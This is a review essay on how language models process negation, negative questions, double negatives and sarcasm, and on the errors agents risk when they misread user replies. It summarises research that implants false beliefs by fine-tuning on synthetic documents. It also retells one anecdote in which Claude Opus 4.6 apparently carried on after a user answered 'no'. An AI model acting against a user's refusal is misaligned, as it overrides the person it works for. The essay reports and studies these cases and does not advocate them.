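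Zhou and colleagues studied a different kind of negation in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and compared its scores for a right ending ("dog") and a wrong one ("frog"). On 648 sentences without negation, the right ending scored higher 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. On the negated versions, it scored higher only 45% to 58% of the time.

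The models were not guessing, even though those figures look like chance. Adding "not" shifted the balance towards the right ending in 95% to 98% of the pairs. But a large shift can still leave the wrong ending ahead. For example, "frog" might be twenty times as likely as "dog" in the plain sentence and only twice as likely after "not", so the model would still be more likely to produce "frog".

In the two models that they studied most closely, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, negation is processed step by step as follows:

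1. In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the word that it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the state at "amphibian" whether the sentence contained a "not".
2. Attention in the middle layers carries the combined meaning to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses the next word. In Llama this happens around layer 14 of 32, and accuracy drops sharply if the researchers switch off attention there.
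3. Slightly later, around layer 17 in Llama, other attention heads promote words that usually accompany "amphibian", such as "frog". Accuracy *rises* if the researchers switch these off.

Zhou and colleagues call the behaviour in the last step a shortcut, because these heads follow the usual association despite the "not". They found signs that models acquire it early. In copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of training, accuracy on negated sentences first fell sharply and then partly recovered, a dip that random guessing would not produce.

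Switching off attention from a middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy on negated sentences in all six models. Llama rose from 51% to 68%, Mistral from 45% to 66%, and Qwen2.5, which gained least, from 58% to 65%. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences, which inflates the results. Even so, about a third of the answers were still wrong, so shortcuts in the later layers can't fully explain the errors.

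In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a model could get a negation right. It could promote animals in general and push down the amphibians, which they call suppression. Or it could work out what "not an amphibian" means, for example a mammal, and promote words that fit, which they call construction. The logit lens, applied to the middle layers, showed "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

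Words of this kind were among the most promoted in over 80% of examples, and words for the negated concept were among the most suppressed in over 30%. The researchers conclude that models use both construction and suppression but rely more on construction. The 80% figure is generous because an example counted if one suitable word was among the top ten in any of nine layers. Suppressed words may also be harder to interpret than promoted ones, which would make suppression look rarer than it is.

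### A shortcut or a weak correction?

In Yoon and colleagues' paired questions, models repeated a ruled-out answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The researchers also used activation patching to study the internal workings of four of the open models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. They found that the "not" has little direct influence on the last token of the prompt. It first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Its effect then reaches the last token through those and other words in the middle layers.

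There it shifts the model's state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted this shared shift from cases that the model had handled correctly, the original answer came back in up to 49% of them. The shift doesn't seem to contain a particular alternative. It changes what the later layers do:

- Attention heads that fetch the original answer from a word such as "Spain" become weaker, so "Madrid" loses support.
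- Other heads strengthen the kind of answer that the question calls for, in this case a city.
- Individual units in the feed-forward networks, called neurons, promote a favourite answer of that kind, for example "Paris".

When a question rules out an answer, a model tends to give the same favourite answer whichever one is ruled out, so it is more likely to fail when the ruled-out answer is its favourite. For example, a model whose favourite city is Paris is especially likely to answer "Paris" when asked "What is not the capital of France?" Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer in 66% of cases when that answer was also its favourite under negation, and in 47% when it was not.

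In the paired test, greater confidence was associated with more repetition. This is the opposite of what we would expect from classical accounts of how people understand negation. On those accounts, people first bring the original meaning to mind and then use it to work out what to exclude, so knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to avoid saying "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues then compared successes with failures and found the same changes in both, but weaker in the failures. Under negation, one Gemma attention head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successes, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. They also tried strengthening the correction in failed cases. Removing the information that the selected heads retrieved from those words changed the answer in 5% of cases, doubling the change in the selected neurons did so in 41%, and doing both did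 so in 42%. More than half of the failures remained after both changes, so other parts of the model must contribute.

According to all three accounts, models usually register the "not". This weakens Jang and colleagues' suspicion that large models treat a rare "not" as a grammatical mistake, at least if that means discarding the word early on. A model could still register the "not" and then answer the question that people normally ask. Rana found, as did Yoon and colleagues, that the more strongly a model favours an answer beforehand, the harder it is for a negation to change that answer.

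Zhou and colleagues argue that the model's mechanism for negation works but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues instead blame the mechanism itself, which they say corrects too weakly and promotes the answer the model already favours, whether or not the question excludes it.

The shortcut and weak-correction accounts are partly different descriptions of the same behavior. An attention head that retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" is useful for plain questions. After a "not", one researcher may call the head a shortcut, while another may say the model failed to reduce its effect. But the two accounts suggest different fixes. If shortcuts are to blame, switching off the responsible heads should be enough, yet doing so in Gemma 3 12B had very little effect. The neurons mattered far more. Rana's results for Qwen point the same way, since the feed-forward networks differed more between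 successes and failures than attention did. The weak-correction account currently looks stronger for instruction-following models, though the evidence comes from few models.

The two studies also describe the successes differently. In one, models build a meaning for "not gas", while in the other they fall back on a stock alternative. This may be because the studies asked different kinds of questions. "Not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, which a model can represent as a single concept, but "not Madrid" leaves thousands of cities with nothing in common, so a model could prepare little more than a default choice.

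Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna because the models' internal states are not public. Both repeated ruled-out answers about as often as the open models did, which makes a similar cause plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Training on claims marked false

Negations can also appear in training data, where a warning such as "this is false" can fail more completely than a negation in the prompt.

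In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, which means they trained the finished model further on new text. They used 40,000 AI-written documents that presented a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Afterwards the model treated most such claims as facts. It used them in tasks that never mentioned them and defended them when challenged.

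The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims. The model could read the warnings, since it easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked about them directly.

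Models probably absorb a claim despite a warning because this kind of fine-tuning trains them to predict each next token, and the short warning comes before some 500 tokens of text that assert the claim. Absorbing the claim helps the model predict nearly all of that text. If the same happens with instructions, a company that fine-tunes an assistant on old procedures marked "do not follow" could inadvertently teach it those procedures.

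A false claim in a prompt also looks different inside a model from one learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the internal states of Qwen3 8B. These words appeared clearly when the prompt stated a false fact. After fine-tuning on documents that asserted the fact, they largely disappeared for that fact, but not for false facts that the documents did not assert. The documents carried no warnings that the fact was false, so the words might still appear to some degree after training on documents with such warnings.

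One kind of label did prevent the belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each one with an instruction to *pretend* that the false claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the belief. They attribute this to the training having changed how the model plays a role rather than what it says when answering truthfully. The same instruction was only partly effective at the top of documents.

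Models can also learn which labels to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on made-up definitions, each marked with one of two random strings of letters. One string marked definitions that always agreed with the rest of the training text, and the other marked definitions that never did. In a second round of training on new definitions, the model absorbed more from those with the reliable string, although nothing in that round showed which string was reliable. The difference was small but grew with model size. A warning like "this is false" may therefore be more effective if earlier training has shown the model that text with that warning is inconsistent with the other training text.

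## Do double negatives and negative questions flip a model's yes and no?

Negative questions (yes/no questions that contain a negation) can lead to answer-matching failures even when the model hasn't missed the "not", because people differ in what they mean by "yes" when they answer one. Suppose an agent is about to clear space on a server and asks the developer, "Don't you want the backups kept?" The developer types "Yes." Most English speakers would take this to mean that the backups should stay, but a Japanese speaker might mean "Yes, that's right, I don't want them kept."

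### Two ways to say yes

In a polarity-based answer system, "yes" affirms the positive version of the question, so here it means the developer wants to keep the backups. In a truth-based system, "yes" confirms the negative statement, so it means the developer does not want to keep them. Some languages also have a special word for contradicting a negative.

| Answer system | The backups should stay | The backups can go |
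|---|---|---|
| Polarity-based | "Yes" | "No" |
| Truth-based | "No" | "Yes" |
| With a special word | German "doch", French "si" | German "nein", French "non" |

Linguists usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based, according to *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), but speakers don't always follow this classification. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No" and mean the same thing. German "doch" and French "si" are less ambiguous, since they can only mean that the negative statement is wrong.

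The English question "Do you mind if I delete this?" poses a related problem. It contains no "not", but "mind" means "object", so strictly "no" gives permission and "yes" refuses it. Yet people who are happy with the deletion often reply "Sure" or "Yeah, go ahead", because they are answering the implied request rather than the literal question. If the user types only "yes", an agent can't tell from that word alone whether it has permission. None of the studies below tests this kind of question.

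### A million replies

Huang, Lu and Cai ran by far the largest of these studies. They gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in each of six languages (English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French) and collected 1.1 million replies. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly with reasoning switched off or set low. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and others were negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). In one version of the test, the model had to answer in a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no".

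The researchers read each of those sentences in two ways. They applied a fixed rule to the opening word alone, counting "yes", "doch" and "si" as affirming the term in the question and "no" as affirming the opposite. Separately, Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted, ignoring the opening word. If a model answers "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" with "Yes, I do not agree", the rule records agreement and the judge records disagreement.

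The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. These figures are averages over the 48 combinations of model and language. They exclude replies without a clear verdict, which leaves about 71,000 replies to each kind of question.

The judge can be wrong too, so the researchers had three stronger judge setups recheck a sample of the conflicts. These agreed with the first judge's reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain ones. Very roughly, then, the opening word actually contradicts its sentence about 30% of the time after a negative question and 2% after a plain one.

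This is a big effect, but 31.3% is not an inversion rate, because the models mostly gave the same verdict on what Finn did and changed which word they opened with. Huang and colleagues scored each model's verdict on each story from 0 to 1 and compared the scores across question forms. When models answered in a free sentence, the scores after plain and negative questions had a typical correlation of 0.94 and differed by 0.05. Scores based on the opening word alone had a correlation of 0.73 and differed by 0.22.

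So a person who reads the whole reply will usually get the right verdict, but a program that keeps only the first word will get the wrong one almost a third of the time. The one-word verdicts that Elkins and Chun scored have a similar weakness, since the models' own reasoning sometimes contradicted them.

### English, Chinese and the exact wording

Huang and colleagues also worked out which answer system the models used by checking whether "yes" or "no" came before each opinion. The table shows how often the opening word followed the polarity-based system, averaged over the eight models.

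| What the question negates | English example | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verb of thinking | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 96% |
| An adjective | "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 21% |
| A verb of approval or disapproval | "Do you not agree with it?" | 22% | 47% |

The middle row shows the contrast one would expect from a textbook. When models answer that Finn did wrong, they tend to open with "yes" in English and with a word for "no" in Chinese. A program that applied the English rule to the Chinese replies would misread about four in five of them.

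But in the bottom row, English is less polarity-based than Chinese, so knowing the language is not enough to interpret the answer. (The Chinese questions in that row include a rhetorical word, roughly "surely", so the match isn't exact.) "Don't you think it was wrong?" sounds as if the speaker expects a yes. "Do you not agree?" sounds more like a real question about whether the listener disagrees, and the models mostly used "yes" to mean that they disagreed.

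Models also differ from one another when the language and wording are the same. On "Do you not oppose it?" in Japanese, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 leaned towards the polarity-based system, while Claude Haiku 4.5, also made by Anthropic, leaned towards the truth-based one. On the English questions in the bottom row, individual models ranged from 1% to 50%.

Some of this may reflect a bias towards the word "no" rather than an answer system. The bias appeared in every language, even on plain questions. Going by the opening word, the share of answers meaning that an act was wrong was typically about 22 percentage points lower when the question was "Was it wrong?" than when it was "Was it right?"

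In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five older models on 3,394 questions about legal texts and reported that they leaned towards "no" in English. I don't think the evidence supports that conclusion.

Braun asked each question in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Answering "no" to the "disagree" form means that the clause *is* valid, so the number of "no" answers should match how often the model picked "valid" when offered both options. Braun instead compares it with how often the model picked "void". All five models answered "no" to the "disagree" form less often than they picked "valid".

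The same counts do reveal contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to the "agree" form 1,289 times but "no" to the "disagree" form only 269 times, so it must have contradicted itself on at least 1,020 questions, or 30%. The minimum for the other three open models is between 20% and 28%. For GPT-4o it is only 2%, although the actual rate could be higher because contradictions in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

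The negative question "Don't you agree?" caused less trouble. All five models said "yes" to it slightly more often than to "Do you agree?" (47% versus 42% for GPT-4o), as people might when a question invites agreement.

### When the literal answer is the odd one

That invitation to agree also complicates the most dramatic result on negative questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* gave 29 models a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed, mostly without letting them reason first. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that…?" and others "Is it not correct that…?" The paper treats the two wordings as equivalent when scoring answers.

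Average accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" and 33.6% when it used "not correct". These averages include a matching pair of questions about what is "valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%.

Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 18% is consistently giving the answer marked wrong. But in ordinary English, a lawyer who asks "Is it not correct that you were in the office on Tuesday?" expects a yes. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity but still scores answers only by the literal reading. Some of the largest drops were in the strongest models, while four small models did slightly better with "not correct". The stronger models may have learned how people use the phrase, but the test can't show whether that explains the pattern.

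### What does "yes" delete?

For an agent, the harder problem is interpreting a "yes" from someone else. Suppose it asks, "Do you not want to keep the backups?" and the developer types "yes". There are two possibilities:

- The developer means "Yes, I want to keep them." If the agent deletes them, that is an inversion, and possibly a permanent one.
- The developer means "Yes, that's right, I don't want to keep them." If the agent keeps them, that is an omission, and the developer can ask again.

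If 70% of developers mean that they want to keep the backups, an agent that always assumes so will be wrong about the other 30%, however well it understands English. It might be wrong more often if it expects people to answer as models do. Huang and colleagues found that on questions like "Do you not agree?", models used "yes" to confirm the negative about 78% of the time, so an agent with that expectation would usually delete the backups. This is a guess, because the study tested how models answer such questions, not how they interpret users' answers. The agent could have avoided the problem by asking "Delete the backups?"

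A model may also go against a "no" to a plain question. In *Shall i implement it?*, a developer posting as bretonium (2026) shared an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked that question, received a "no" and apparently went ahead anyway. Readers suggested that earlier instructions had told the model not to ask for permission. This is a single anecdote, and it doesn't involve answer systems, because "no" is an unambiguous answer to a plain question.

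### Two negatives in one sentence

Double negatives come in at least three kinds, and each goes wrong in its own way.

| Kind | Example | What the speaker means | A misreading that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | "It's not impossible to restore the logs." | Someone can restore them | Missing one negative: nobody can |
| Weakening | "I'm not unhappy with the layout." | The layout is acceptable | Missing the "not": the layout is bad |
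| Negative concord | "I don't want no backups." | No backups | Cancelling the negatives: some backups |

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) points out that "not not x" doesn't always mean x. "Not impossible" does mean "possible", because the two words are contradictories and one of them must be true. But "happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, which can both be false, so someone who is "not unhappy" may not be happy either. Linguists call this kind of understatement litotes. A model that treats "not unhappy" as "delighted" gets the direction right but the strength wrong, which is a much milder error than an inversion.

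A model that ignores every negative will interpret "not impossible" correctly by accident, because the two negatives cancel out. A useful test therefore has to compare double negatives with single ones.

There are few tests of how models handle double negatives and negative questions. The 2024 survey *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* found that double negation had received little attention, and controlled tests on models from 2025 and 2026 are still scarce. The tests below measure comprehension or word prediction, not whether a model follows a request.

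*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) compares double negatives with single ones by looking at which continuations a model predicts. "It is brown" can follow "Ana has a dog" or "It's not true that Ana doesn't have a dog", but it makes no sense after "Ana doesn't have a dog". The models had trouble treating the double negative as equivalent to the plain sentence, perhaps simply because double negatives are more complicated and probably rarer. Adding "in fact" to the continuation made it more likely after a double negative, although the phrase doesn't affect the logic, so the models were apparently reacting to particular words as well as to the negatives.

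The benchmark on probability words also includes a double negative: given that Savir will probably be at a party, is it true that it is *not* probable that he will *not* be there? Across all 29 models and all ways of asking, accuracy was 57.8%. Based on the published averages, it was roughly 75% for affirmative question forms such as "Is it true that…?" and 41% for negated ones such as "Is it false that…?", which add a third reversal. The expected answer is slightly debatable, because if "probable" means a chance of at least 50%, then at exactly 50% it is probable both that Savir will come and that he won't.

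### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

Some sentences contain so many negatives that the literal meaning is the opposite of what nearly everyone intends. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) traces the most famous one, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", to a 1979 paper by Wason and Reich. People take it to mean that nobody should ignore a head injury. Its literal meaning is easier to see by comparison with "No head injury is too trivial to be treated", which means that doctors should treat even the most trivial. With "ignored" in place of "treated", the sentence means that people should ignore all head injuries.

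In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed people and 31 models sentences of this kind, then asked questions such as "Can you ignore head injuries?" They counted the literal answer, "yes", as correct. People gave that answer 28% of the time, GPT-5 83% and OpenAI's o3 64%. The people saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer, so some of their errors may come from the time limit.

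This result is a clear win for GPT-5 on logic, but it is a little worrying for how the model would follow requests. Someone who tells an agent that "no error message is too minor to be ignored" almost certainly wants to hear about every error, and an agent that follows the literal meaning would report none. GPT-5 might still work out what the user wants, because the test covered what the sentence means and not what its writer wanted.

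### Dialects in which two negatives make one

Negative concord, in which several negatives express a single negation, is ordinary grammar in African American English and many other varieties. In Brazilian Portuguese, "não gosto" and "não gosto não" both mean "I don't like it" (*negativas*, 2025). Speakers can also drop the first "não" and say "gosto não". A model that cancels negatives in pairs would reverse the meaning of "não gosto não", and one that relies on a negative before the verb might miss the negation in "gosto não".

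The best recent evidence on English comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), which tested whether models could identify features such as negative concord in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. About a dozen excerpts contained negative concord, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found all of them with or without reasoning. But only a third of the excerpts it flagged without reasoning contained negative concord, compared with nearly four fifths when it reasoned first.

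The models had a definition and an example of the construction, and they were asked only to identify it, not to say what the speaker meant. A model could label "I don't want no backups" correctly and still make the backups. Testers would also need to do more than add extra negatives to standard English. According to earlier research that De Timmerman and colleagues cite, inserting dialect features by rule lowers models' scores on reasoning tests much less than having people rewrite the questions in African American English.

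## Do models take sarcasm at face value?

Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a message that contains no negative word. Suppose an agent edits a program and, for the second time that day, breaks the build, the process that turns source code into a working program. The developer writes, "Great, you broke the build again." A model that takes "great" as praise commits an attitude failure.

### What the listener has to work out

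On Grice's account of irony, a listener who hears "It is great that you broke the build again" replaces the literal meaning with its contradictory, "It is not great that you broke the build again." The listener has to reverse only "great", because the speaker means the rest sincerely. Reversing the whole sentence would give "You didn't break the build", which is false.

Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the use-mention distinction*, proposed instead that an ironic speaker echoes a thought or remark to show contempt for it. The listener has to work out what "great" echoes, perhaps the agent's cheerful promise that the edit would work, and recognise that the developer now finds that promise ridiculous. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, defended the claim that all verbal irony is an echo against critics who objected that the source is often vague.

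On a third account, described in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006), the speaker only pretends to perform a speech act and expects the audience to see through the pretence. The developer is pretending to be someone who loves broken builds, and the listener has to notice this and work out whom the pretence mocks. Some theorists combine pretence and echo. *Pretence and echo* (2014) distinguishes weak hybrids, which use the second mechanism only for unusual cases, from strong hybrids, on which all irony needs both.

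A model could satisfy Grice's account by reversing one word of praise, but the other two accounts require some idea of what the developer expected and what happened earlier in the conversation. None of the three covers the further step of concluding that the developer wants a working build, which takes the same kind of inference as understanding an indirect request.

Much sarcasm doesn't mean the opposite of its words. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" The second half is a question, so it has no opposite. In "The sun is out and I am at work yay", from *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025), both facts are true and only the "yay" is insincere. A model that learned to reverse every sarcastic sentence would make new mistakes with remarks like these.

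### How often models notice

Singh and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a model takes written sarcasm at face value. They collected 150 sarcastic texts in each of three varieties of English and asked two small open models to explain the sarcasm. The models could also answer that a text was not sarcastic or that they needed more context. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B gave those two answers with a plain prompt and with one that led it through five steps of reasoning about the speaker's intent.

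| Variety | "Not sarcastic", plain prompt | "Needs context", plain prompt | "Not sarcastic", five steps | "Needs context", five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 4 (3%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australian | 36 (24%) | 9 (6%) | 4 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| Indian | 18 (12%) | 43 (29%) | 1 (1%) | 13 (9%) |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because Gemma with the plain prompt scored higher on the Australian texts (70%) than on the Indian ones (59%) but took twice as many of the Australian texts at face value. On the Indian texts, it more often indicated that it was missing something, which is a much safer mistake for an assistant that can ask the user what they meant.

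Letting Gemma search the web cut the "needs context" answers on Indian texts from 43 to 4. The number of texts it labeled "not sarcastic" stayed at 18 for the Indian texts and 36 for the Australian texts, probably because the model doesn't look anything up when it detects no hint of sarcasm.

The five-step prompt's near-perfect result may overstate how well it works, because all 450 texts were sarcastic and a model that called every text sarcastic would have scored 100%. The prompt also pushes models toward that answer, since one of its steps is to draft an explanation of the sarcasm. Dialect may not be the only cause of the differences between varieties of English, since the Australian texts averaged 48 words and the American ones 19.

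Sarc7, a test by Gao and colleagues, includes both sarcastic and sincere remarks. It has 690 lines of television dialogue with the preceding conversation, and the model has to label each line as one of seven types of sarcasm, such as "deadpan", "polite" or "raging", or as not sarcastic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy, 57%, when it reasoned step by step. The published scores for each type imply that about 351 of the lines were sincere, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would have scored 51%, only six points lower.

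Claude recognised 91% of the sincere lines but named the right type for only about 22% of the sarcastic ones. It took some of the other 78% at face value, but not necessarily all. Gao and colleagues report that models often fell back on either "not sarcastic" or "deadpan" when unsure. Both answers count as errors in the headline scores, even though a model that labels an angry remark "deadpan" has still detected the sarcasm.

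Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to compare the emotion of the remark with the emotion of the situation. With it, Claude named the right type for about 38% of the sarcastic lines, but it recognised only 66% of the sincere ones and mistook the rest for sarcasm. An assistant that made this mistake would misread sincere thanks and might ignore a real instruction. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a more serious concern among users, that ChatGPT can't tell sarcasm from a genuine psychological crisis.

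### Do small specialised models do better?

Several researchers have reported that small models trained on sarcasm recognize it better than much larger general models. *The Register Gap* (2026) reports that small models beat GPT-4 in this way on a benchmark called SarcasmBench, and that step-by-step reasoning could make models worse at the task. In Sarc7, however, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of all five models.

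In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested how well models detect sarcasm in headlines that mix Hindi and English. DistilBERT, a small model from the generation before chatbots, got 84% right after training. Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 4, which were given no examples, got between 50% and 60%, where guessing would get 50%. On the original English headlines, the same four models got between 61% and 69%.

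I doubt this shows DistilBERT understands sarcasm better. The sarcastic headlines all came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the sincere ones from HuffPost. DistilBERT had trained on 18,760 headlines from the same two outlets, so it could score well by learning each outlet's style. The general models had to judge an isolated headline translated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two annotators found 15% of a sample of the translations unsatisfactory. Satirical headlines are also very different from an annoyed user's sarcasm, because they aren't addressed to someone who did something wrong and there is no earlier conversation to make the sarcasm clear.

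Most papers in this field also introduce a new method and report that it performs best, so researchers have little reason to get the best out of the ordinary models they compare it with. *Commander-GPT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of detecting sarcasm in posts with images among several models. Its abstract reports an improvement of 19.3% over earlier methods, while its introduction gives 4.4% and 11.7%. *RAM-SD* (2026) and *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) also propose multi-agent systems. The papers disagree about which existing models detect sarcasm best. *RAM-SD* describes large language models as the state of the art, while *Commander-GPT* reports that small trained models still do better.

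None of these scores comes from a leading model of late 2026. The newest models Sarc7 tested were Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the other tests used mainly small open models. Current models are probably better at recognizing sarcasm, but the published scores don't show by how much.

### People miss it too

Written sarcasm is hard for people, and writers tend not to realise it. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments on email and concludes that people overestimate how well they can convey tone in writing. It attributes this to writers' difficulty in setting aside their own perspective. A writer "hears" the sarcasm while typing, but the reader gets only the words, without the gesture, emphasis or intonation that would mark it in speech.

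The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three later studies with similar results. Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger measured how accurately people judged the emotional tone of emails from friends and strangers. People did badly, and some mistook a caustic remark for praise, which is the error at issue here.

A model shouldn't have to score 100% to count as competent. On Sarc7, a trained human annotator scored 0.67 out of 1 on a measure that gives every category equal weight, and the best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.37. That gap is large, but sorting sarcasm into seven types is an unusual skill, and the annotator had learned the definitions.

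The human results also cast doubt on the answer keys. The Sarc7 labels record what four annotators thought the speaker meant. A fifth annotator's agreement with them shows that readers interpret the lines similarly, but not that their interpretations are correct. If readers often misjudge a writer's tone, some of a model's "errors" may be correct readings that the annotators missed, and asking the writers what they meant would show which ones.

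Recognizing sarcasm can also depend on local knowledge. *The Register Gap* describes how Nigerian speakers can signal sarcasm by switching from standard English into Pidgin. An annotator from elsewhere could easily miss the switch, and so could a model trained mostly on text from elsewhere.

### Noticing sarcasm and responding to it

Users don't normally ask an assistant to label a remark, so its response matters more than its label. A few studies suggest that a model can label sarcasm correctly and still respond to it badly.

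*(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) pairs ironic scenes with sincere ones. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had to choose what the speaker meant from four options. It gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.95 in 25 sincere scenes but only 0.48 in 25 ironic ones. In one ironic scene, a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a new pupil who did poorly on her entrance examination. The model gave the literal meaning, "The student is smart," a probability of 0.99.

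When the researchers instead asked whether the speaker was being ironic or literal, the same model gave "ironic" an average probability of 0.88 in the ironic scenes. It could often label a remark correctly and still choose the wrong meaning. But the model also gave "ironic" a probability of 0.45 in the sincere scenes, so part of the 0.88 reflects a general tendency to answer "ironic".

*Is the Pope Catholic?* (Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) tested models on their replies instead of multiple-choice answers. Five open models read short stories that ended in a non-literal remark, 25 ironic and 60 of other kinds, and replied as the listener. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was closer to one that fitted the speaker's real meaning or one that fitted the literal meaning. Averaged over the four kinds of remark, only 50% to 55% of the replies fitted the real meaning, close to the 50%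 expected by chance.

Having a model state the speaker's intention first helped a little, raising Mistral's score to 60%. When Mistral was told the intention and the type of non-literal language, its score rose to 75%, but a quarter of its replies were still wrong.

Some of that quarter may come from the scoring, since GPT-4 agreed with human annotators only 77% of the time. The standard could also be too strict. When a character claims to have a list of a million books to read, "That's quite an ambitious reading list" counts as a literal misreading, though many people would say it playfully. The models are also old, but *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found a related gap on other pragmatic tasks, none of them involving sarcasm. Models were better at judging whether language suited its context than at producing language that did.

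### Sarcastic praise out loud

The closest thing to a test of sarcastic praise is *ParaS2S*, in which Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) played voice models the same sentences in sincere and sarcastic tones. One sentence was "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" A model should accept the compliment if the tone is sincere, but ask what was wrong with the answers if it is sarcastic.

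An automatic judge that was given the intended tone scored each reply from 1 to 5. A model that replied perfectly to the sincere version and gave the same reply to the sarcastic one would score about 5 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 3.

| System | Average score on the sarcasm items |
|---|---|
| Text pipeline that ignores tone of voice | 3.01 |
| GPT-4o audio | 2.96 |
| Gemini | 3.26 |
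| Text pipeline given the correct tone | 4.79 |

GPT-4o did no better than a system that couldn't hear tone, and Gemini did only slightly better, as we would expect if both mostly took the sarcasm as praise and thanked the user. The average scores don't prove this, because mediocre replies to both tones would also average about 3, but Yang and colleagues report that models often scored 5 on one tone and 1 on the other. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chi and colleagues that models followed the words when the voice conflicted with them.

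Training can apparently fix much of this. Yang and colleagues trained an open model, Kimi-Audio, on suitable replies and then rewarded it for producing them, which raised its sarcasm score from 2.67 to 4.54. The rewards came from a version of the judge that scored the model, which may have inflated the improvement, but human raters also found that the model had improved.

These scores don't carry over directly to typed requests. The researchers chose sentences whose words gave no clue to the speaker's feelings, so the only clue was the voice. A typed message has no voice, but when a user is annoyed, the reason usually appears earlier in the conversation, which the model can read.

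### "Sure, go ahead and delete everything"

Gao and colleagues warn that an AI system might carry out a sarcastic command, but they did not test for it, and apparently nobody else has published a test of how often agents obey commands like "Sure, go ahead and delete everything" when the user means the opposite. The scores above don't measure this, because they come from headlines, television dialogue and short stories. A model that misses the sarcasm in a headline might still stop when the command comes from an angry developer who has just scolded it.

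A paired test could measure the rate. Each item would need three versions:

1. **Sincere.** The agent has listed some temporary files and asked whether to clear them. The developer replies, "Sure, go ahead and delete everything."
2. **Sarcastic.** The agent has just deleted the wrong folder and asked whether to carry on. The developer replies with the same words.
3. **Plain.** The situation is the same as in the second version, but the developer writes, "Stop. Don't delete anything else."

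The tester should count only items on which the agent deletes the files in the first version and stops in the third. The first condition excludes agents that never delete anything by default, and the third version provides the plain statement of the user's wish that the inversion rate requires. The inversion rate is then the share of those items on which the agent deletes files in the sarcastic version. If the agent asks "Do you really want me to?", the tester should count that separately, since the agent hasn't deleted the files.

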